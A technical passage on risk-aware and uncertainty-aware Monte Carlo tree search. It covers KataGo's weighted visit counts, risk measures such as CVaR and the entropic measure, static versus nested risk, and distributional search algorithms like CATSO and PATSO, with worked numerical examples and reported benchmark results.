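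Fractional counts also raise the doubtful branch's exploration bonus, so during selection they act as optimism in the face of uncertainty. If both branches have 100 visits and priors of 0.5, and *c*<sub>puct</sub> is 1.1, each gets a bonus of 0.08 without weighting. With weighting, the doubtful branch counts as having 25 visits, and its bonus is 0.24 against 0.06 for the other. If the two branches had equal values, every visit would go to the doubtful one until the weighted counts were level. After that, it would get about four visits for each visit to the other, because each of its visits counts as only a quarter.

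According to KataGo's documentation, version 1.9.0 is about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release, or about 50 Elo stronger if the older program uses the best constant value of *c*<sub>puct</sub>. That gain includes the effect of a second change, which scales *c*<sub>puct</sub> at every node by roughly the standard deviation of the evaluations below it, so the search explores more where results vary widely and less where they are stable.

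Lc0's developers tested the two changes separately in chess, using an experimental version of the engine. Weighting gained about 20 Elo at long time controls with BT3, one of the project's newer networks. Scaling *c*<sub>puct</sub> gained about 5 Elo at long time controls and about 10 at short ones, and the developers did not recommend it without more testing. Their settings cap an evaluation's weight at 1.03, so almost all of the effect of weighting comes from discounting doubtful evaluations rather than promoting reliable ones.

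### How a penalty starves a branch

A penalty for uncertainty in the selection rule reduces visits to uncertain branches, even though more visits might resolve the uncertainty. KataGo's fractional counts have the opposite effect.

Suppose a position has two moves. Move A has an average of 0.50, an uncertainty of 0.05 and a prior of 0.98. Move B has a prior of 0.02 and one visit, which returned 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.30. The search uses PUCT with *c*<sub>puct</sub> = 1.25 and adds β times the uncertainty to each average. The last column shows how many total visits the position receives before the search tries B again, if A's figures stay the same.

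| β during selection | A before bonus | B before bonus | Visits needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 45 |
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 309 |

Now suppose that the doubt about B lasts for only one move, and that the positions after it have a value of 0.65 and an uncertainty of 0.02. A second visit would raise B's average to 0.625 and lower its uncertainty to 0.16. With β = −1, B's score would then be 0.465, higher than A's 0.45. But a pessimistic search with 200 visits never makes that second visit, so the program plays A and still records B as doubtful.

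The exploration bonus keeps growing for a move that isn't being visited, so the search eventually returns to it. If the move has a low prior and the search is short, though, the bonus may not grow enough for this to happen. The same problem occurs at every node along a line, so the search may miss a good line that needs several moves with uncertain evaluations in a row.

The danger is smaller when the penalty assumes independent errors. Both the penalty and UCT's bonus then shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the penalty only cancels part of the bonus. If *C* = √2, the evaluations have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the penalty is five standard errors, the bonus exceeds the penalty once the parent has 23 visits. A penalty for shared errors does not shrink until the search finds positions with less uncertain evaluations, and it makes the search less likely to explore in order to find them.

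A program can also use extra computation on uncertain positions. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* describes a search over written solutions that divides a fixed budget between rescoring partial solutions and expanding new continuations. It uses reinforcement learning to learn how to divide the budget. Rescoring averages out the randomness of Monte Carlo dropout, but it doesn't remove errors shared by every version of the scoring network that dropout produces.

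### Exploring optimistically and choosing pessimistically

The remedy for starvation is to use one rule for searching and another for choosing the final action. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli et al., 2024) gives the example of two actions with estimated values of 15 ± 10 and 20 ± 2. The first could be worth as much as 25 and the second at most 22, so the search should examine the first more closely. If time runs out before it does, a cautious program will play the second, because it is worth at least 18 and the first might be worth only 5.

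Greshler and colleagues' best search method stores a probability distribution for each action's value and follows the action with the highest upper quantile. The quantile rises with the number of visits to a position, so that the search eventually tries neglected actions that have a small chance of being the best. The backup gives each position the distribution of the maximum over its actions' values. Greshler and colleagues assume that the actions' errors are independent because they know of no efficient method for the correlated case. This can overestimate the position's value when the errors are correlated. For example, two actions worth 0.50 ± 0.20 have an expected maximum of 0.61 if their errors are independent, but only 0.50 if they share one error.

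Greshler and colleagues found that this backup inflated the values of uncertain positions and often led to poor final choices. They therefore tried a rule for the final choice that ignores the backed-up distributions. The rule adds the rewards along each branch to the value distribution at its leaf, then picks the branch with the highest value at a chosen quantile. A low quantile makes the choice pessimistic.

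Greshler and colleagues tested these rules on computer-generated mazes, with a network that had trained on 150 mazes and played on new ones. They gave the program the actual size of the network's error as the uncertainty of each estimate, computing it from the shortest path through the maze. The optimistic search solved far more of the new mazes than an AlphaZero-style search with the same network, and choosing the final move by a low quantile improved the results significantly further. The search kept its advantage when they randomly distorted each uncertainty by up to 20%.

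No real program has a signal that identifies every position the network evaluates correctly, and such a signal provides most of the information a pessimistic rule needs. When the uncertainty estimates came from an extra network output or an ensemble, optimistic search did no better than ordinary search. The maze results therefore support combining optimistic search with pessimistic choice in principle, and indicate that the practical difficulty is estimating the error.

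Epistemic MCTS could use the same combination, searching with a positive β and choosing its move with a negative one, since it stores averages and uncertainties separately. But the stored numbers are averages over visits, and an optimistic search often visits uncertain moves. Suppose a position just below the root has a reliable move worth 0.60 ± 0.05 and an uncertain one worth 0.30 ± 0.40. With β = 1 they score 0.65 and 0.70, so the search favours the uncertain move. If that move takes 80% of the visits, the position has an average of 0.36 and an uncertainty of 0.33, which gives a lower bound of 0.03, even though a player there could choose the reliable move and have a lower bound of 0.55.

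Choosing the most visited move at the root has a similar flaw, because a high count may reflect exploration rather than quality. Jaldevik (2024), in *General Tree Evaluation for AlphaZero*, points out that choosing by visit count makes sense only for certain ways of building the tree. A breadth-first search, for instance, would visit all moves equally, so its counts would give no basis for choosing between them. Jaldevik proposes calculating values from the finished tree with new weights that balance a high expected value against a low variance of the estimate. This beat AlphaZero's usual rule in some small grid worlds, most clearly when the search was short.

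Another solution is to back up the highest of the moves' lower bounds, as two-player programs that back up intervals do. In the example, this gives the position its correct value of 0.55, however the search divided its visits. But taking the maximum brings back some of the optimizer's curse, because the highest lower bound is more likely to belong to a move whose error the program has underestimated.

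## Variance penalties, quantiles and conditional value at risk

The penalties so far are multiples of a standard deviation or an estimated error. They grow with spread in either direction, so a move can lose value because it might turn out better than expected. Finance and robotics use several alternatives, called risk measures, each of which turns a distribution of returns into one number.

### Five scores for one distribution

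Let *X* be the return of an action, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where higher is better. (Finance papers usually define these measures for losses, with the signs reversed.) The mean-variance score is μ − λσ², and the score used in earlier sections is μ − βσ. The other three are the quantile, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and the entropic measure:

$$q_\alpha=\min\{x: P(X\le x)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du,\qquad \text{Ent}_\theta=-\frac1\theta\ln E\bigl[e^{-\theta X}\bigr].$$

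The constants λ, β and θ set the strength of the penalty, and α is the fraction of outcomes counted as the bad tail. The quantile is the value at the edge of that tail, and CVaR is the average of the outcomes in the tail.

Suppose an action has these possible returns:

| Return | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |

The mean and variance are both 6, and the standard deviation is 2.45. With λ = 0.5 the mean-variance score is 3, and with β = 2 the mean minus two standard deviations is 1.10. The 20% quantile is 5, because returns of 0 make up only the lowest 10%.

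The worst 20% consists of the 10% chance of a 0 and a third of the 30% chance of a 5, so the 20% CVaR is 2.5. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) split the boundary outcome this way in *Beyond Expected Values* when they compute CVaR from a list of outcomes. Averaging everything below the quantile, as CVaR is commonly described, works only for continuous distributions and would give 0 here.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) also gives an equivalent definition of CVaR as the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities, if no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 20%, a probability can grow at most fivefold. The adversary raises the probability of a 0 from 10% to 50% and assigns the other 50% to the return of 5, so the mean is again 2.5.

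The entropic measure averages *e*<sup>−θX</sup>, which is largest for bad outcomes, and converts the result back to the original scale. With θ = 0.5, the return of 0 accounts for 71% of that average despite its 10% probability, and the score is 3.93. For a normal distribution, the measure equals μ − θσ²/2, which is a mean-variance score.

### Where the scores fail

The next table adds two harder cases. One is a coin toss that pays 0 or 10. The other is the distribution above with its worst return changed from 0 to −100.

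| Score | Original | 0 or 10 | Worst return −100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 6.00 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.5 | 3.00 | −7.50 | −517.00 |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | 1.10 | −5.00 | −68.06 |
| 20% quantile | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 20% CVaR | 2.50 | 0.00 | −47.50 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.5 | 3.93 | 1.37 | −95.39 |

The coin toss can never do worse than an action that pays 0 for certain, yet both variance-based scores put it below 0. A smaller β causes this error for fewer gambles but doesn't eliminate it. If a free ticket pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, its mean minus β standard deviations is negative whenever 0 < *p* < β²/(1 + β²). For β = 2, the score is negative for every ticket with some chance of winning below 80%, and for β = 0.5, for every ticket with some chance below 20%.

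Variance penalties can also favor the worse option when outcomes are losses. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two robot controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Adding the variance to the mean gives 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second, even though its cost is never lower and is sometimes higher. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation gives 3.62 and 3.58, which leads to the same wrong choice.

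The quantile passes this test, but in the last column of the table it stays at 5 even though the worst return has fallen by 100. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a robot that ranks costs by a quantile accepts a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion to save 0.01 elsewhere. CVaR also never ranks the coin toss below a guaranteed 0, but unlike the quantile, it falls when the tail gets worse.

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out four conditions for what they called a coherent measure of risk. All five scores meet one of them, that adding a fixed amount to every return raises the score by that amount. For returns, the other three are:

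- *Monotonicity*: an action that is never worse than another does not score lower.
- *Scaling*: doubling every return doubles the score.
- *Diversification*: two returns added together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

| Score | Monotonicity | Scaling | Diversification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-variance | no | no | no |
| Mean minus β standard deviations | no | yes | yes |
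| Quantile | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | no | no |

The quantile can also penalize diversification, for the same reason that it ignores how bad the outcomes in the tail are. For example, if two independent bets each pay 10 with probability 85% and otherwise 0, the 20% quantile of either bet is 10. Splitting the stake equally between the bets lowers the chance of ending with nothing from 15% to 2.25%, but it also lowers the 20% quantile to 5. CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes rises from 2.5 to 4.44.

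The effect of a risk setting depends on the scale of the values, so a setting tuned in one program may not suit another. With θ = 0.5, the entropic score of the coin toss is 27% of its mean when the prizes are 0 and 10, but 88% when they are 0 and 1. A mean-variance penalty tuned for values from 0 to 1 is twice as harsh on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1.

CVaR also has drawbacks. It ignores everything above the tail, so at the 20% level it scores the coin toss and the certain 0 equally. It is also sensitive to a few bad values within the tail. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that an arbitrarily small contamination of the distribution can move CVaR by any amount, whereas the quantile is robust to it. Game values are bounded, which limits the effect. If 99% of evaluations are 0.6 and 1% are a spurious 0, the mean is 0.594,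 the 10% quantile is 0.6 and the 10% CVaR is 0.54. The spurious values lower CVaR ten times as much as they lower the mean, which is a problem if the low values in the tail are evaluator errors.

### Static and nested risk

A search can apply a risk measure to a sequence of events in two ways. *Static* risk applies the measure once, to the total return. *Nested* risk applies it at every step, starting from the end, and uses each result as the value of the position where that step began.

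Suppose two successive gambles each pay 0 or 10 with equal chance. The total is 0 with probability 25%, 10 with probability 50% and 20 with probability 25%. The worst 50% of outcomes is split equally between totals of 0 and 10, so the static CVaR at the 50% level is 5. The nested version first computes the 50% CVaR of the second gamble, which is 0 whatever the first one paid. The first gamble then leads to 0 + 0 or 10 + 0, and the 50% CVaR of that is also 0.

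The gap widens as the sequence gets longer:

| Gambles | Mean total | Static 50% CVaR | Nested 50% CVaR | Chance that the total is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 37.7 | 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 100 | 82.4 | 0 | about 1 in a million |

Nested CVaR subtracts 5 for every gamble, while the static penalty grows roughly with the square root of the number of gambles, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The same difference arose for evaluator errors, between adding standard deviations and adding variances. Static CVaR at level α lets the adversary multiply a probability by 1/α once, whereas nested CVaR allows this at every step, for a factor of 1/αⁿ over *n* steps.

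In return, nested risk offers consistency. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example at the 10% level. From state A, one action loses 4 for certain. The other gains 2 with probability 90% and otherwise leads to state B. At B, the player can take a certain 0 or a gamble that wins 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 with probability 10%.

From A, reaching B is the worst 10% of outcomes, so the static CVaR is the mean outcome at B. The gamble has a mean of 0.7 and the certain option gives 0, so the best plan is to gamble. But a player who reapplies the 10% level at B values the gamble at −2, the outcome in its worst tenth, and takes the 0. The player abandons the plan although nothing unexpected has happened. A nested planner values B at 0 from the start, so it never plans to gamble.

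Gagne and Dayan then add a loss of 5 three more unlucky steps beyond B. The probability of reaching it from A is one in 10,000. Static CVaR hardly changes, since it can raise that probability to at most one in 1,000. Nested CVaR multiplies the probability by ten at each of the four steps, so the loss of 5 counts as certain and the certain loss of 4 becomes preferable.

### What this means for a search tree

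Nested risk suits tree search because each node's value depends only on its children's values. For CVaR, the backup that Trinh and colleagues take as their target is

$$V(s)=\max_a \text{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(r+\gamma V(s')\bigr),$$

where *r* is the reward for the step, *s′* is the random next position and γ is the discount. With α = 1 this is the ordinary expected-value backup.

Static CVaR has no such rule. At B the right choice depends on the 90% chance of receiving 2 elsewhere, and nothing in the tree below B records that chance. Storing full distributions does not help. If B passes A only the distribution of its locally best action, A receives a certain 0 and the plan worth 0.7 is lost. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved more generally that for undiscounted problems of fixed length, the mean and the entropic measure (or scores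 that rank actions identically) are the only continuous measures sure to give the best plan when each node picks its own best action. Quantiles, which are not continuous, also fail.

There are ways round this. One popular method stores the risk level as an extra number at each node and adjusts it along the path, so that the 10% level at A becomes 100% at B. Hau and colleagues showed that this correctly evaluates a fixed plan but can miss the best one, however finely the program divides the levels. A sounder method uses another formula for CVaR:

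$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_z\Bigl(z-\frac1\alpha E\bigl[\max(z-X,0)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

For a fixed target *z*, the only unknown is the expected shortfall below *z*, which a program can back up like any other expectation. With *z* = 1, the gamble at B has an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the certain 0 has a shortfall of 1, so the program picks the gamble, as the plan from A requires. The program must repeat the calculation for many targets and keep track of the reward collected so far, which is already recorded in a tree node's path from the root.

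The entropic measure needs none of this when there is no discount, because its static and nested values agree. With θ = 0.5, each 0-or-10 gamble is worth 1.37 and two of them are worth 2.75 by either method. With a discount, Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use θγ<sup>h</sup> at depth *h*, which at γ = 0.9 and depth 20 is 12% of the original θ. The drawback of the entropic measure is that it depends on the scale of the returns. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the mean and the worst case have static versions that can also be decomposed step by step. *RASR* (2022) uses the entropic value at risk, a relative of the entropic measure that is coherent but cannot be decomposed in this way.

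Nested caution also makes a branch's value depend on search depth when the evaluator is trained to predict average returns. Before any search of the two gambles, such an evaluator correctly returns their average total, 10. After the search expands the first gamble, the two possible totals are 5 and 15, and the 50% CVaR is 5. Expanding the second gamble lowers it to 0. The value falls only because the search has replaced each gamble's average with its lower tail. A deeply searched branch will therefore look worse than an equally good branch that has barely been searched, unless the evaluator has learned to predict nested values instead of averages.

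A milder level at each step reduces the effect. An α of about 0.89, for example, limits the adversary to a tenfold increase over 20 steps. But branches differ in how many chance events they contain, so the same α applies more total caution to some than to others. Majumdar and Pavone, who recommend nested measures for robots, concede that the resulting value is harder to interpret than a static measure's.

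### What the distribution has to describe

All these measures turn a given distribution into a score. They were designed for random outcomes, such as dice rolls, market prices or a slipping wheel. In a deterministic game with known rules, a line of play leads to one position, so a risk measure over outcomes returns that position's value at every level of caution.

The evaluations below a node vary in such a game, but they are not a distribution of outcomes. Their CVaR has the same flaw as a power mean with *p* below 1. It lowers a position's value because of bad moves that the player would never choose.

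A risk measure accounts for evaluator error only if its distribution is over possible evaluators. The two ensembles from the discussion of evaluator error each have five outputs that average 0.60. The 40% CVaR, the average of the lowest two outputs, is 0.565 for the ensemble whose outputs nearly agree and 0.40 for the one whose outputs do not. This penalizes uncertainty about the evaluator, so it applies even in deterministic games such as chess.

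The result also depends on where in the tree the program applies the measure. Suppose a node averages two leaves. One network gives them 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Taking the lower output at each leaf and then averaging gives 0.3, although the node averages 0.6 under both networks. To avoid this, the program has to carry each network's values up the tree separately and apply the measure at the end. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, studied planning with unknown transition probabilities, which covers this case if each leaf is treated as a lottery with an unknown chance of winning. They proved that, under technical conditions, the only measures of this kind that allow an exact node-by-node backup are the mean, the worst case and the best case, which rules out even the entropic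 measure.

A single measure can cover both chance and model uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the CVaR of the total return under a prior over possible models, and shows that the resulting plan avoids both kinds of uncertainty. However, the measure does not separate the two, just as the standard deviation could not separate the lottery from the unfamiliar Go position.

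Changing the risk measure also adds no information about the evaluator. The adversary in CVaR can raise the probability of a bad value already in the distribution, but it cannot introduce a value that no ensemble member returned. If all five networks output 0.7 for a position worth 0.3, every score in this section is 0.7.

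## Tree search that stores distributions of returns

Calculating a risk measure requires the distribution of returns, but an ordinary search tree stores only their average. If one action always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal chance, both end up with an average of 5 and can't be distinguished by their stored values. Distributional search instead stores the distribution of returns for each action. Trinh and colleagues developed two such algorithms for nested CVaR, CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) and PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism).

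### How CATSO and PATSO work

When the search takes action *a* in position *s*, it receives a reward *r* and arrives at a next position *s′*. It then records the sample

$$q=r+\gamma\,V(s'),$$

where *V(s′)* is the current value of the next position. Only actions have distributions. Each position has a single number as its value.

CATSO rounds *q* to the nearest point on a grid and adds 1 to that point's count. Every count starts at 1, so all grid points are equally likely before the first visit. PATSO stores each distinct value of *q* as a "particle" with its own count instead of using a grid. One version caps the number of particles and makes room for a new one by merging the two closest into their weighted average.

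To select an action, both algorithms use Thompson sampling, the random draws that Wasserstein MCTS also uses. This picks each action about as often as the data make it likely to be the best. Here the program draws a whole distribution for each action instead of a single value. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. With low counts, the drawn probabilities scatter widely around the recorded frequencies. With high counts, they stay close. The program computes the CVaR of each drawn distribution and follows the action with the highest value of

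$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{draw})+C\,\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

The bonus grows faster than UCT's. An action that scores 1 point below the best still gets roughly 100 of 10,000 visits if *C* = 1, compared with fewer than 20 under UCT with its standard constant. This helps keep a pessimistic selection rule from giving some actions too few visits.

For the backup, the program computes each action's CVaR from the actual counts, without a random draw, and averages these scores by visits:

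$$V(s)=\sum_a\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a).$$

With α = 1, this is the mean backup. At the root, the program plays the action with the highest CVaR, again without a draw or a bonus.

### One update by hand

Take a position with two actions, a grid from 0 to 10 in steps of 2, a tail level of 25%, *C* = 1 and no discount. Action A has returned 4 twice, 6 three times and 8 once. Action B has returned 0 once and 10 three times. With the starting counts included, CATSO stores:

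| Grid point | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count for A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Count for B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

1. *Draw.* Suppose the Dirichlet draw for A gives the six points probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 35%, 15% and 10%. The worst 25% consists of 5% at 0, 10% at 2 and 10% at 4, so the CVaR is 2.4. A draw of 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 10% and 50% for B gives 0.8.
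2. *Select.* The bonuses are 0.73 for A and 0.89 for B, which makes the scores 3.13 and 1.69. The search follows A.
3. *Sample.* The step pays a reward of 1 and leads to a position with a value of 5.4, so *q* = 6.4. CATSO rounds this to 6 and raises that count from 4 to 5.
4. *Rescore.* A now has a total count of 13, and a quarter of that is 3.25. The lowest 3.25 counts are one 0, one 2 and 1.25 of the 4s, with an average of 2.15. Before the update, A's score was 2.00. B's score remains 0.40.
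5. *Back up.* The position's value becomes (7 × 2.15 + 4 × 0.40)/11 = 1.52, up from 1.36.

If the search stopped here with this position as the root, the program would play A. A search that compared averages would choose B, whose returns average 7.5, compared with 5.8 for A.

CATSO gives A a score of 2.15, although A has never returned less than 4, because of the starting counts at 0 and 2. PATSO has no starting counts and would give A a score of 4.0. CATSO's prior therefore has the side effect of penalising actions with few visits. The effect is larger on a fine grid with a narrow tail. With 100 points from 0 to 10 and a level of 5%, an action that always returns 10 still scores only about 5 after 1,880 visits, because the starting counts at the 99 lower points fill the whole tail.

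A second side effect, in both algorithms, is that each sample keeps the value the next position had when the sample was taken, even if the search later revises that value. Suppose an action always leads to the same position, whose value is 2 for the first 50 visits and 6 from then on. Although nothing about the action is random, its 5% CVaR is 2 after 1,000 visits and 5.6 after 10,000.

### What the theorem guarantees

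Trinh and colleagues prove that, after *n* rollouts, the expected error of the root value satisfies

$$E\bigl[\,|V_n(s_0)-V^*(s_0)|\,\bigr]\le\frac{c}{\sqrt n},$$

where *V*\*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is the root's true nested CVaR and *c* is a constant that depends on the problem. Ten times as many rollouts cut the bound to about a third.

The proof assumes a tree of finite depth, bounded rewards, finitely many possible next positions for each action, and a single best action at every position. It also assumes that the estimates at the bottom of the tree, which come from playing on with a fixed policy, converge to their true values at the same rate. A neural network that returns the same wrong value on every visit violates this condition. In moving from one level of the tree to the next, the proof evaluates all past samples with the latest value of the next position, but the published pseudocode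 keeps the old values. The difference should fade as early samples become a small share of the total, but it can matter in a short search.

Storing the distribution approximately adds a further error. This error is at most proportional to Δ/α for CATSO, where Δ is the grid spacing, and to ε/α for capped PATSO, where ε measures how far merging has moved the distribution. The bounds divide by α because CVaR averages over only a fraction α of the outcomes, so a distortion concentrated there counts 1/α times as much. The bound for CATSO is too cautious, since rounding to the grid moves each sample by at most Δ/2 and so can't change the CVaR of one action by more than Δ/2. Merging can change the CVaR much more. If an action has returned 0 once and 5 nineteen times, its 5% CVaR is 0, but merging the two particles would raise it to 4.75. PATSO merges the closest pair first, so an isolated low return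 will usually keep its own particle.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of the root value, not the quality of the chosen action. Trinh and colleagues call the gap between the true and estimated root values "simple regret", a term that usually means the value lost by playing the recommended action. In their experiments, more accurate root values did not correspond to better actions.

### Results on five benchmarks

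Trinh and colleagues compared their algorithms with UCT and two UCT variants, one using max backup and the other the power mean. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, depending on the task, then tested the resulting choices in 200 fresh rollouts. CATSO used a grid that expanded as returns came in, and the theorem does not cover such a grid. PATSO used capped particles. The table gives the average return in the worst tail, followed by the number of catastrophes per 200 rollouts. Return scales differ between tasks.

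| Task (catastrophe) | Tail | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky treasure (failed gamble) | 25% | −10.00 / 119.8 | 2.00 / 0 | 2.00 / 0 |
| Gridworld shortcut (falling off a cliff) | 5% | −14.55 / 8.1 | 0.00 / 0 | 0.00 / 0 |
| Guarded maze (heavy penalty from a guard) | 25% | −0.132 / 61.7 | −0.042 / 1.3 | −0.039 / 0 |
| Betting game (bankruptcy) | 25% | −16.00 / 21.1 | −5.61 / 2.0 | −13.71 / 8.5 |
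| Autonomous vehicle (largest cost on a risky road) | 5% | −31.70 / 2.8 | −31.37 / 3.4 | −28.24 / 0 |

The two UCT variants did about as well as UCT. CATSO and PATSO avoided nearly all catastrophes in the first three tasks, but each had one weak result. In the betting game, PATSO still lost 13.71 in its worst quarter, and the standard deviation of CATSO's result across runs (5.63) was as large as its average loss.

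CATSO gained almost nothing in the vehicle task. The agent drives seven road sections. A lane always costs 4, while a street costs 2, 3 or 5 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Seven streets would cost 23.8 on average and 31.1 in the worst 5% of cases, close to the results for UCT and CATSO. Seven lanes would always cost 28, close to PATSO's result. CATSO apparently failed to find the cautious, all-lane route. Its starting counts may have contributed, since it used 100 grid points and a 5% tail, but it succeeded in the gridworld with the same settings.

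CATSO nevertheless estimated the root value more accurately in the vehicle task, with an error of 1.43 against PATSO's 5.06. In the betting game, PATSO had the smaller error but the worse tail. An accurate estimate of the root's value therefore doesn't ensure a good choice of action.

The treasure task shows how caution can lower the average return. The safe option returns 2, while the gamble returns 500 with probability 40% and -10 otherwise, for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO chose the safe option. UCT chose the gamble, which is the right choice if the goal is to maximize the average return, and lost about 60% of the time.

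None of the competing methods was designed to avoid bad tails. The results show that searching for good tails finds them more often than searching for good averages, but they do not establish whether storing a distribution works better than a simple penalty on the spread. Trinh and colleagues also tuned the tail level separately for each task and evaluated the results at that same level.

### Distributions that serve exploration

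Earlier searches stored distributions for a different purpose, to help divide their visits. Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2012), in *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, passed normal approximations of value distributions up the tree so that the search could use estimates of both value and uncertainty. Their method clearly outperformed UCT on artificial trees whose true values were known. Bai, Wu and Chen, in *Bayesian Mixture Modeling and Inference based Thompson Sampling in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out that this backup is slow because it has to compute the distribution of the maximum over each node's children.

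DNG-MCTS models the return from each position as a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. For each position, it stores four numbers that define a probability distribution over the mean and variance, along with Dirichlet counts of how often each action has led to each next position. During selection, it samples a mean for every next position and a set of transition probabilities, combines them into one expected return per action, and takes the action with the highest one. When the search ends, it plays the action with the highest estimated average return.

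DNG-MCTS samples from a distribution over a position's *mean* return, so the spread is roughly the standard error and shrinks with every visit. The distribution only helps the search explore. In the long run, DNG-MCTS favors neither an action that always returns 5 nor one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability.

Bai and colleagues tested this on ten instances of the Canadian traveller problem, in which a driver discovers which roads are blocked only along the way. With 10,000 iterations per decision and optimistic rollouts, the total cost across the instances was 1,647 for DNG-MCTS and 1,706 for UCT. But each iteration took two to four times as long as UCT's, so the advantage might disappear with equal computing time, unless the simulations are slow. *Thompson Sampling based Monte-Carlo Planning in POMDPs*, a later paper by Bai, Wu and colleagues, adapts the method to problems where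 the agent cannot observe the full state.

### Caution through a utility function

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) consider decisions a person makes only once, such as choosing a medical treatment. Their program applies a utility function to the total return of each simulation and maximises the average utility. A concave function, which flattens out as returns increase, makes the program cautious.

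The total has to include what the agent has already collected. Suppose the utility is the square root of the total, and the agent must choose between a certain 4 and a coin toss for 0 or 10. If it has collected nothing so far, the certain 4 has a utility of 2 and the toss averages 1.58. If it has already collected 100, the toss is better, with an average utility of 10.24 against 10.20. The method passes each simulation's total up the tree, so it optimises a score of the whole return, and risk does not compound at every step as it does with nested CVaR.

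The same rule covers decisions with several objectives. In the Fishwood test problem, an agent gathers fish and wood, and its utility is the number of fish it can cook. Each fish takes two pieces of wood to cook, so whether the agent should fish or gather wood next depends on what it already has.

Hayes and colleagues' distributional version, DMCTS, keeps many running averages of the utility for each action. After each simulation, the program flips a coin for each average and includes the new result only on heads. The averages then differ by about as much as expected from sampling noise. To select an action during the search, the program picks one average at random for each action and follows the highest, which is an approximate form of Thompson sampling. The final choice of action uses all the data.

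In a test with a concave utility, DMCTS achieved higher utility than a version that explored with a UCT-style bonus. Both versions maximised the same utility, so the gain came from better exploration. With only one or two averages per action, the search became greedy and missed good options. Using more than 100 brought no further improvement.

Some risk measures don't require storing a distribution. Santos and colleagues store one entropic estimate per action where UCT stores an average, and prove that the error of the root value shrinks as 1/√*n*. But the constant in their convergence rate for a single decision grows as *e*<sup>2θR</sup>, where *R* is the largest possible cost and θ is the degree of caution. This factor is 7.4 when θ*R* = 1 and 485 million when θ*R* = 10, so the guarantee is of little use to a very cautious planner.

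### Limits on tail cost

For a self-driving car, progress and crashes are different things, and a single score has to trade one against the other. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, keep reward and cost separate. Their CVaR-MCTS maximises the average reward on condition that the CVaR of the total cost stays below a limit. With one type of cost, it selects the action with the highest value of

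$$Q+\beta_R\,e-\lambda\,\bigl(\widehat C+\beta_C\,e-B\bigr),\qquad e=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}.$$

*Q* is the action's average reward, *Ĉ* its estimated tail cost and *B* the remaining cost budget. The weight λ rises when the tail cost exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. The constants β<sub>R</sub> and β<sub>C</sub> set how much the program allows for sampling noise in the reward and the cost.

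A rarely tried action gets a bonus for the reward it might bring and a penalty for the cost it might incur, so its net bonus is (β<sub>R</sub> − λβ<sub>C</sub>)*e*. When λ exceeds β<sub>R</sub>/β<sub>C</sub>, the net bonus is negative and the search avoids actions because it has seldom tried them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the estimated tail cost meets the limit and every internal node has enough visits, then with high probability the true tail cost is within a tolerance of the limit. For the worst 10% of outcomes, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 148,000 visits per node.

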